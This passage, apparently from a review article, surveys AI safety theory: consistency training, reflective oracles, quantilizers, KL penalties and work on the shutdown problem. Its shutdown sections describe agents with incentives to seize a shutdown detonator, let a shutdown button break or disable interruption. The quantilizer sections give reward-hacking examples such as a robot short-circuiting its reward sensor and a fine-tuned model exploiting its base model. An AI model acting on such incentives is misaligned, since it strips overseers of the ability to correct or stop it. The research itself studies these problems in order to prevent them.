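It is also doubtful how consistent this model was before any training. It gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, including many for which it could not have had evidence. A model that does this for every statement can pass most consistency checks even if its probabilities are not sensible, and Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent consistency is probably overconfidence. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones.

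Readers judging these results have to rely heavily on the author's own records. He kept the criteria he set in advance in the project's files rather than in an outside registry, and he used language models as referees. He did report the criteria his experiments failed, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

### Whether logical induction made the difference

Dragonevskiy says he borrowed the intuition behind logical induction. In the same passage he credits 2014 work by Boaz Barak and David Steurer, which also describes the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power. Logical induction arguably deserves some of the credit because it put limits on de Finetti's bookie, and Dragonevskiy organised his definition and experiments around limited traders.

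But Dragonevskiy's main experiments didn't need a trader that searches for bets. With only two statements, the best bet is known in advance, so the penalty is a simple formula that can be derived from de Finetti's 1937 work. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, Mark Schervish and colleagues were already measuring incoherence by guaranteed losses in 2002, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained language models to answer paraphrased questions consistently in 2021. Andrews and Sarkar took essentially the same measure of profit directly from de Finetti's theorem, and Andrews had proposed using such measures as training penalties a month before Dragonevskiy's preprint.

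In 2024 Paleka and colleagues had already suggested training a forecaster against an opponent that searches for checks the forecaster will fail. They do not cite Garrabrant and colleagues, though Pallavi Sudhir, who shared first authorship, certainly knew that work and had published an alternative to it ten months earlier. He may have taken the idea from Garrabrant and colleagues without citing them, but the paper presents its measure as an improvement on earlier consistency checks and builds it from a standard prediction market design.

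The limit on traders yielded one prediction of its own, that a model trained against bets on two statements would become more consistent on new pairs but not on groups of three. Probabilities for "A and B" behaved as predicted. But in all ten runs of the experiment with the calibration term, the model also became more consistent about chains of three, such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". The limit was therefore not a reliable guide to what the model would learn.

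The older literature was probably enough to produce the main experiments. Logical induction more plausibly contributed to the experiment in which Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a trader, a small neural network that had to find profitable bets. The network chose among four opportunities and four decoys, without being told which were which, and learned to put 75% of its money on the opportunities. The language model became about as consistent when trained against the network as when trained against the formula. But a person had written all eight options, and Dragonevskiy has not tested whether a trader can find contradictions in ordinary text that nobody has prepared for it, where searching would have the greatest advantage over a fixed list of rules.

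## Reflective oracles and agents that predict one another

A market of traders can learn to predict a program that runs independently of it. Predicting another agent is harder because that agent may be making predictions in return. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever and see one another's moves. They proved that if the players' priors give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching strategies alone.

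### The grain of truth problem

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because a player's best response to a class of strategies usually lies outside the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small exception from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in its class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. Against any mixture of these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. That response is also in the class, so two players who use it have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If tit-for-tat is added to the class, the best response falls outside it.

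*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose player 2's prior leaves out player 1's best response, and we add it. Player 2's beliefs change, so its own best response may become a strategy that player 1's prior leaves out. Adding that strategy changes player 1's best response, and so on. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to itself.

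The class of all computable strategies fails this test because the best response to a mixture of all computable strategies is generally not computable. AIXI's hypotheses don't include another AIXI for the same reason. Proofs published between 1997 and 2005 by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young show that no class can combine certain desirable properties. Until the work on reflective oracles, the only classes known to pass the test were small ones like the example above.

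### The oracle and the program that defies it

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. No pair of moves is consistent with this, because the loser could always have won by switching. Giving both players an imaginary device that reports which ordinary programs halt would not help, because they could use it to predict ordinary programs but not each other.

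Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined a device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. These programs can also flip coins, so their output may be random. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
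- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle randomises each answer independently, even when a program repeats the same query.

The third rule handles programs built to contradict the oracle. Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, and x would be 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, and x would be 0. The only consistent value is x = ½, where M outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

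A more elaborate version of M could ask the same question twice and output 0 only if both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², which is ½ when x is about 0.71. An oracle that answers yes about 71% of the time is therefore consistent with this program too.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's output probability to any precision. It queries the threshold ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and continues halving the range, which is 1/1,024 wide after ten queries. But it can never confirm that the probability is exactly ½, because an answer at the exact threshold looks like any other. Leike and colleagues proved that this limit prevents any program from relying on a reflective oracle to tell which programs halt. They also allowed queries about programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability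 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may count the remaining 0.2 toward either output.

### Why such an oracle exists

The liar program involves one unknown number, but a complete oracle involves infinitely many, because any program can query the oracle about any other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of the original existence proof, which uses two infinite tables. The first lists, for every program at every stage of its run, a probability that it will output 1. The second lists, for every query, a probability that the oracle will answer yes.

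Any pair of tables determines which new pairs are allowed. Each entry in the new first table depends on the next step in a program's run. If the program is about to halt, the entry is its output. If it is about to flip a coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two possible next stages. If it is about to consult the oracle, that average is weighted by the probabilities in the old second table. For each program, the new second table has yes for thresholds below the program's probability in the old first table, no for thresholds above it, and any number from 0 to 1 for a threshold equal to it.

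A pair of tables that is among its own allowed successors gives a reflective oracle, because its entries agree with how the programs behave when they use it. The proof that such a pair exists uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the proof about probabilistic truth did. Among other things, the theorem requires that any average of two allowed successors is also allowed, and the oracle needs random answers to meet this condition. If it could only answer a definite yes or no at the exact threshold, both answers would be allowed but their average would not, and the liar program would make a consistent oracle impossible.

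This argument proves that an oracle exists but gives no way to compute one. Leike and colleagues added a search that converges to one. They number all the queries and consider finite tables, where a table at level k answers the first k queries using only multiples of 2^(−k). To test a table, the search runs the programs in those queries for k steps each and checks that no answer contradicts the results. If the table passes, the search looks for a longer, slightly adjusted table at the next level that also passes. If there is none, it goes back and tries another table.

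The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every level. Each level has finitely many tables, so the search eventually stops revising that level. The answers therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit-computable. But nobody can tell when a given answer has settled, and level 10 alone has about 10³⁰ tables.

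### From answers to equilibria

Fallenstein and her co-authors used the oracle to define an agent. Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (u(1) − u(0) + 1).

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If u(0) is 0.8 and u(1) is 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0, the better action. E simulates the world with the agent's action fixed. That world may contain other agents of the same kind, but the simulation does not loop, because each of them makes one query and then acts.

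In Matching Pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two players show heads, and let a win be worth 1. Heads earns the first player s₂ on average and tails earns 1 − s₂. With these values, the formula makes the first player's E output 1 with probability s₂, so the first player shows heads if the oracle reports that s₂ is above ½. Similarly, the second player shows heads if the oracle reports that 1 − s₁ is above ½. If s₂ were above ½, the first player would always show heads and the second would always show tails, so s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below ½, the same steps would make it 1. So s₂ and s₁ are both ½. Both players in effect toss fair coins, with the randomness coming from the oracle, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

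Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on the agents' queries. Classical game theory has to start from a list of the players, but here each player is part of the program that describes the world.

They also proved a partial converse. Given n queries about programs that each consult the oracle at most B times, and only on those same queries, one can build a game with n × (2B + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium supplies the oracle's answers. For ten queries and at most three consultations per program, the game has 70 players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore be used to calculate small oracles.

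The link with equilibria also exposes a weakness, because many games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and both do well if they both keep left or both keep right. Under one reflective oracle both drivers keep left, and under another both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each predicts the other wrongly and they crash. The theorem covers only agents that share an oracle, so it in effect assumes they have already agreed on an equilibrium for every game they might play.

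Making the oracle limit-computable does not remove the assumption that agents share it. Two designers could search the tables in different orders and reach different oracles. These oracles can differ greatly because a program that never halts can have any output probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and acknowledge that it is hard to justify. They find it more reasonable when a single agent uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

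### A class that contains its own best responses

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues fixed a reflective oracle and considered the class of all strategies that a program with access to it can carry out. The class includes every computable strategy, because a program doesn't have to use the oracle. They then had to show that the class contains a Bayesian mixture of its own members and the best response to that mixture.

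Ordinary programs have trouble with the mixture because there is no general way to tell in advance which programs will run forever, and those that do leave some probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the missing probability consistently whenever one program queries it about another. A program with access to the oracle can therefore produce a complete set of predictions at least as good as the mixture's, up to a constant factor.

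To find the best response, the program estimates each action's long-run reward, which it can do to any precision because distant rewards count for less and less. But if two actions are exactly equally good, no finite calculation will reveal this, and a program that kept calculating until one proved better might never stop. So the program makes the same kind of query as the agent in Matching Pennies. The answer identifies the better action if there is one, and if the two tie, either answer will do.

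An agent that holds a prior over this class and responds optimally is therefore in the class itself, so other such agents give it positive probability. This allows a version of AIXI whose prior includes worlds containing other agents like itself.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class lacks purity, one of the properties he assumed. Purity requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only makes moves the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. The class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. This strategy has no deterministic counterpart, since any deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th program for some t, and in round t it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes.

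In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. Foster and Young argue that adding a small random bonus to the payoffs makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so rational players won't randomise and a good predictor can exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues reply that these bonuses can be any real numbers, almost none of which a program can specify, while their theorem applies only to payoffs that a program can specify. For those payoffs, the oracle's treatment of programs that never halt is flexible enough to make the ties exact.

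### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players have to learn the rules as well as one another's strategies. Leike and colleagues show this with Matching Pennies. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The second wins a third of the rounds, though it could win every round by predicting the pattern. It keeps showing heads because it began almost certain that showing tails even once would mean earning nothing ever again. Winning a third of the time looks better than that, so it never shows tails and never sees evidence against its belief. Its prior gives the true rules some weight, but too little to affect its behaviour.

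Thompson sampling fixes this problem. Every so often, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. The second player would eventually pick a hypothesis on which showing tails does no harm, and would learn that it is harmless. Leike and colleagues state that if every agent uses Thompson sampling in any computable environment, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. The agents need not know the game, or even that other agents exist. The strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is. The 2016 paper omits the proofs for several agents, which it defers to Leike's doctoral thesis.

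Even with this guarantee, agents may plan poorly for situations they never reach, because they don't learn about them. The guarantee also compares an agent only with the best it can still do. If the belief about tails had been correct, a player that tested it would have earned nothing from then on, but would still have satisfied the theorem because nothing better was available. The cautious Bayesian player would have avoided that loss.

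### What the longer version repaired

The 2016 paper also claimed that reflective oracles solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players repeatedly play a game they know. The longer version, finished in 2024 and released in August 2025, acknowledges that the 2016 paper did not prove this solution or state it fully correctly. The 2016 paper constructed a class of environments but not the required class of strategies. It also claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, but they don't need to know this.

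The longer version gives the proof. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with suitable priors over the oracle's class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is surprising in Matching Pennies, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Yet players who care little about later rounds still end up choosing heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often. The deterministic best responses need not be in the class, and at an exact tie the oracle determines the player's move.

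Wyeth and colleagues also extended the oracle to agents with more than two actions, and stated several definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper had left implicit. They corrected a safety margin in the search for a limit-computable oracle. When the search tests a table at level k, it lowers the probability of each answer by this small margin so that it never overestimates a program's probability of giving that answer. The 2016 definition sets the margin at 2^(−k−1), but a later step in the same proof needs 2^(−k). The longer version uses 2^(−k) in both places.

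The researchers' published erratum is minor. One theorem states that if a program can approximate a set of probabilities from below, a program that flips coins can produce outputs with those probabilities. The proof mistakenly gave the first program access to an oracle. The erratum removes the phrase that gave this access, and the theorem doesn't change.

Leike and Taylor worked on both versions, so the second is not an independent check, although it points out mistakes in the first. The 2016 paper appeared at an established conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The longer version had not appeared in a journal when the researchers released it.

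### Self-prediction and partial patterns

AIXI chooses an action by considering every sequence of actions that could follow. With two possible actions and a horizon of twenty steps, there are more than a million sequences. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction. The argument that Self-AIXI would come to behave like AIXI assumed that the agent's real strategy was in the class of strategies it used to predict itself. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class for which this was true.

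Wyeth and colleagues proved that the oracle's class meets this condition, so a self-predicting agent can have a grain of truth about itself. The argument is still incomplete because the 2023 proof also requires a condition on how the agent would behave in situations it does not reach, and nobody has shown that any class satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues also point out a resemblance to existing reinforcement-learning methods in which a program searches ahead, trains a model to imitate the results, and uses the model to narrow later searches. Those methods do not depend on reflective oracles, but the theory might help explain an extreme version of them.

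Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), from a fellowship project that Wyeth co-mentored, applies the same mathematics to plain prediction. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the standard form of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn this pattern, although a normalised form succeeds.

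The reflective predictor learns it, and the proof depends on the predictor being in its own class. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the predictor's own probabilities for the odd bits and gives probability 1 to each even bit repeating the one before. Since the predictor is in the class, so is this hypothesis. If describing the hypothesis takes c bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor always gives the data at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the hypothesis gives them. Both assign the same probabilities to the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even bits. If c is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

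Other proofs have used the 2015 existence theorem. Leike and colleagues relied on it to show that their search never runs out of tables, and Kusum relied on the later mixture construction.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The agents of 2015 use causal decision theory, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma even two identical agents defect against each other.

Meulemans and colleagues reach a different conclusion by changing what the agent predicts. Twelve of the paper's thirteen authors are on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, some of them with university posts as well, and the thirteenth, Hutter, is at Google DeepMind. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its own action can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do, as in evidential decision theory, which recommends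 the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken.

With the payoffs used earlier, suppose the agent believes with probability r that the other player will make the same move as it does. Cooperating then earns 2r on average, and defecting earns r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. Cooperating is better if r is above ¾. An agent that is sure it faces an exact copy therefore cooperates and expects 2 points, instead of the 1 it would expect from defecting. Unlike FairBot, it needs neither the other player's source code nor a proof.

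Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect others like itself. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment, but the theorem does not show that this is enough for r to exceed ¾. A universe with two copies is far more probable than any particular universe with two unrelated agents, but there are vastly more universes of the second kind.

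Their main result about behaviour also does not guarantee cooperation. Agents with a grain of truth approach a state in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its moves correlate with other agents' moves. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Two similar agents that each expect the other to defect no matter what could defect forever and never discover that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. Further conditions are needed to reach an equilibrium based on how similar the agents really are.

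All of this requires a prior with a grain of truth over universes that include the agent. To provide one, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracle. The objection that agents must share something in advance may still apply, since the agents in these universes all use the same inductor.

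The paper has no experimental results section and lists no experiment among its main contributions. The earlier papers are also theoretical. Leike and colleagues thought practical methods could be derived from computable approximations to the oracle, but their own search is far too slow to be practical. Researchers have used reflective oracles in other proofs, and some at a large AI company have drawn ideas from them, but none of these papers applies them to a learned system.

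Meulemans and colleagues argue that the theory is relevant in practice. Language models are first trained to predict text, which includes both the actions of agents and what those agents observe. Developers then usually improve the models by rewarding whatever worked in the past, and treat the ability to predict as only a starting point. Meulemans and colleagues recommend that agents keep using their predictions to anticipate how others will change. Current models may not yet be the kind of agents the theory describes, since the models Tewolde's group tested responded to arbitrary similarity scores much as they did to meaningful ones.

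## Quantilizers and shutdown: results closer to training

No engineer can build an agent that consults a reflective oracle. In the same years, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere also proved results about what a system should optimise, which engineers must decide whenever they train one. Quantilizers limit how hard an agent pursues a flawed goal. Researchers working on the shutdown problem look for goals that give an agent no reason to stop people from switching it off.

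### Sampling from the top fraction

An agent told only to make money on the stock market may cause a crash if that is the most profitable plan. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilizers to limit such damage. A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, γ, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under γ. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10% of what a person might do. MIRI described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

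The quantilizer discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains by 1/q, so its probability P(a) of taking any action a is at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a), summed over all actions a.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent sampled from γ directly. If a person's choice causes a disaster with probability 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one with probability at most 0.01. The probability reaches 0.01 only if all the disastrous actions are in the top tenth. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

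Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. If a rule gives some action a probability above γ(a)/q, and that action is the only harmful one, the rule does more than 1/q times the harm that γ does. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible pattern of harm must therefore give each action at most γ(a)/q. The rule with the most expected utility under this limit gives the maximum to the best actions until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer.

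The guarantee weakens as q shrinks. In the example, a q of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q is tempting because performance seems to improve, but that the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly without warning. MIRI also noted that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A person's risky choices may do as much good as harm on average, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the good.

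The bound on expected harm weakens when an agent makes repeated decisions. If an agent makes two decisions with q = ⅛ each time, it can take a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as often as γ would. If only that pair is harmful, expected harm can rise 64-fold, whereas treating the pair as a single decision would limit the increase to 8-fold. With twenty separate decisions at q = 0.1, expected harm can rise by a factor of up to 10²⁰. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for quantilizing over sequences of decisions, but assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent. An agent that buys or sells one share every minute could violate this assumption, because each trade is harmless by itself but the pattern of a million trades could encode a malicious program for another computer to run.

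An agent that settles for a good enough result might also hand its work to a maximiser, since maximising is one way to get such a result. A quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under γ. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents, so quantilization doesn't solve the problem of trusting successors.

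### Best-of-n sampling and divergence penalties

Developers of language models use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can only be chosen if it is among the n, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its original probability. The expected harm from the best of ten answers is therefore at most ten times that of a single answer, which is the same guarantee a 0.1-quantilizer gives.

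The two methods still choose differently. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten answers is in the model's top tenth. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, as expected from Taylor's optimality theorem.

Another common method is to train the model by reinforcement learning to earn a higher score, with a penalty subtracted for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its original probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. A 0.1-quantilizer makes essentially every action it takes 10 times as likely as it was originally, so its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. For best-of-n sampling, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula log n −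 (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for ten answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives the exact solution to the penalised problem. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This factor increases gradually with reward, whereas a quantilizer multiplies the probabilities of all actions above a threshold by the same factor and drops the other actions. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n sampling gives essentially the same distribution as this kind of training if the rewards first undergo an order-preserving transformation.

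If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised solution raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^β, so a β of 2.3 gives the same tenfold cap as q = 0.1. A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't cap this factor, because it restricts only an average. A policy with a divergence of 2.30 could take a one-in-a-million action about 20% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer with the same divergence would take it at most 0.001% of the time.

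Despite the resemblance, there is no good evidence that either training method came from quantilizers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cites work from 2021 and 2022 by Nakano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues for best-of-n sampling. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the KL penalty in ChatGPT as inspired by earlier work on training language models, and list quantilization separately as a "closely related approach". They also note that researchers have used KL penalties to make training stable and efficient, which has nothing to do with limiting harm. Their earliest examples of the penalty date from 2017, so some influence from Taylor is possible. But people can arrive at such methods on their own. Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization itself in 2017, as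 a way to plan with a learned model of the world, according to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

Cohen and colleagues also found a weakness in these penalties. The original model imitates people, but a policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it has too little evidence to rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator has no divergence from it and still sometimes takes the action. A quantilizer has the same weakness if γ is an imitator, since with q = 0.1 it could take the action 1% of the time.

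Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes an ideal imitator that predicts people's actions with a version of Solomonoff's method. For each program the imitator uses, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward almost perfectly. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the shorter one's weight until the event occurs. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life, while diverging from the imitator by a total of about Δ bits. More data about people helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

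To see whether this matters in practice, they fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B with a KL penalty to the base model. The trained agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, a result they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when uncertain, but the ideal version is intractable and they had no way to test it.

### Experiments with quantilization

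*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adapted quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary learner would stay in the shower, whereas the quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there.

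Suppose at most 0.1% of states have corrupt rewards and the agent picks from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968. For these numbers, the theorem assumes that at least 3.2% of all states pass this threshold. At most about one in 32 of the passing states is then corrupt, so the agent earns at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94 on average, even if corrupt states are worth nothing. Under similar conditions, agents that maximise reward can miss almost all of the true reward available. Everitt and colleagues illustrated the theory with simple experiments. They also defined a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one state, but described it as unsuitable for practical use.

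Carey tested quantilization on harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. Each task had a flawed reward:

| Task | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Moving forward without falling |
| Video Pinball | Score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

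He approximated the quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement-learning agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, for example, the reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. But a network trained to imitate all the demonstrations is a fairer comparison, because it shows whether selecting the best ones helps. The quantilizers did substantially better than this network in Hopper, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

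Taylor's guarantee didn't predict where quantilization would help. Carey showed that the guarantee applies when there is a limit on how much the flawed reward can underestimate an action, and that quantilization has the best guarantee in that case. If the limit is instead on how much the flawed reward can overestimate an action, either imitation or maximising the flawed reward has the best guarantee. If the flawed reward can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks with a limit on underestimation, and quantilization did worse than imitation there. Even in that task, the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, not a network trained on a few hundred games. The experiments applied the idea of quantilization to a learned system but didn't rely on the theorem.

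The definition has also been useful in theory. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules in its formal results.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's work on shutdown began with a person who watches an AI with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it misbehaves. As Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pointed out, this gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the problem into a list of requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

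- It shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It passes the same behaviour on to any subsystems it creates and to modified versions of itself.
- Until the press, it pursues its normal goal.

Utility indifference tries to meet these requirements by compensating the agent for being shut down. Let U_X be its normal utility and U_Y a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent gets U_X if nobody presses the button and U_Y + θ if somebody does, where

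θ = (highest expected U_X) − (highest expected U_Y).

Suppose the agent expects 100 from its normal goal and 1 from shutting down. Then θ is 99, and the agent expects 100 whether or not someone presses the button. It would gain nothing by guarding the button or by tricking someone into pressing it.

But an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed has no reason to keep it working. If maintaining the button would reduce the agent's expected utility from 100 to 99, it lets the button break. For the same reason, it would build a successor without a button if that gave slightly higher expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on unusual ideas about agents.

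The compensation itself may also be faulty. According to the LessWrong entry *Utility indifference*, researchers now believe this version is flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The entry describes the minus sign on U_Y in θ as suspicious, since subtracting a utility can reward an agent for making things worse by that measure. The abstract of *Corrigibility* states that none of the proposals had been shown to meet all the requirements and calls the problem "wide-open". Soares and his co-authors studied the button as a toy model of unwanted incentives and didn't expect anyone to rely on their techniques to install one in a physical machine.

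### Learners that ignore interruptions

A learning agent can develop an incentive to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it one. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charger through a workshop and 7 for reaching it by a longer route. On half of its trips through the workshop, an operator presses a button that stops it, and it gets nothing. A robot that learns from its average results values the workshop route at 5 and takes the longer one. If it could disable the button, it might learn to do that instead.

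In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong formally defined agents that don't learn to prevent or seek interruptions. Roughly, such an agent learns, in the long run, the behaviour that would be best if the interruptions stopped. They proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, already meets the definition. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, regardless of the action taken. In the workshop, the best action is to keep going, so the robot values the route at 10 however often the operator stops it. Disabling the button would take time and, by the robot's estimates, gain it nothing.

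Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the next action even when the operator forces that action, so it values the workshop at 5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that some ideal, uncomputable agents can be made safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment.

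MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called the result a new angle of attack on corrigibility. The result addresses an agent's incentives to prevent or cause a button press, but it doesn't make the agent maintain its button or pass it on to successors. Researchers later observed the predicted difference between Sarsa and Q-learning in small simulated worlds. But the theorem described a property that Q-learning already had, so developers who used Q-learning didn't have to change anything. The proof doesn't carry over directly to proximal policy optimisation, a common method for fine-tuning language models, because it learns from the actions the model actually takes.

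### Training for neutrality

The philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the 2015 requirements in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even if they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. To avoid this result, Thornley dropped the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes, and proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the same-length condition, called POST.

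In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that POST and some further conditions imply that an agent ignores the probabilities of running for different lengths of time when it chooses. For example, if such an agent were equally likely to run for one day or ten, it would not spend 1 unit of value to raise the chance of ten days to 90%.

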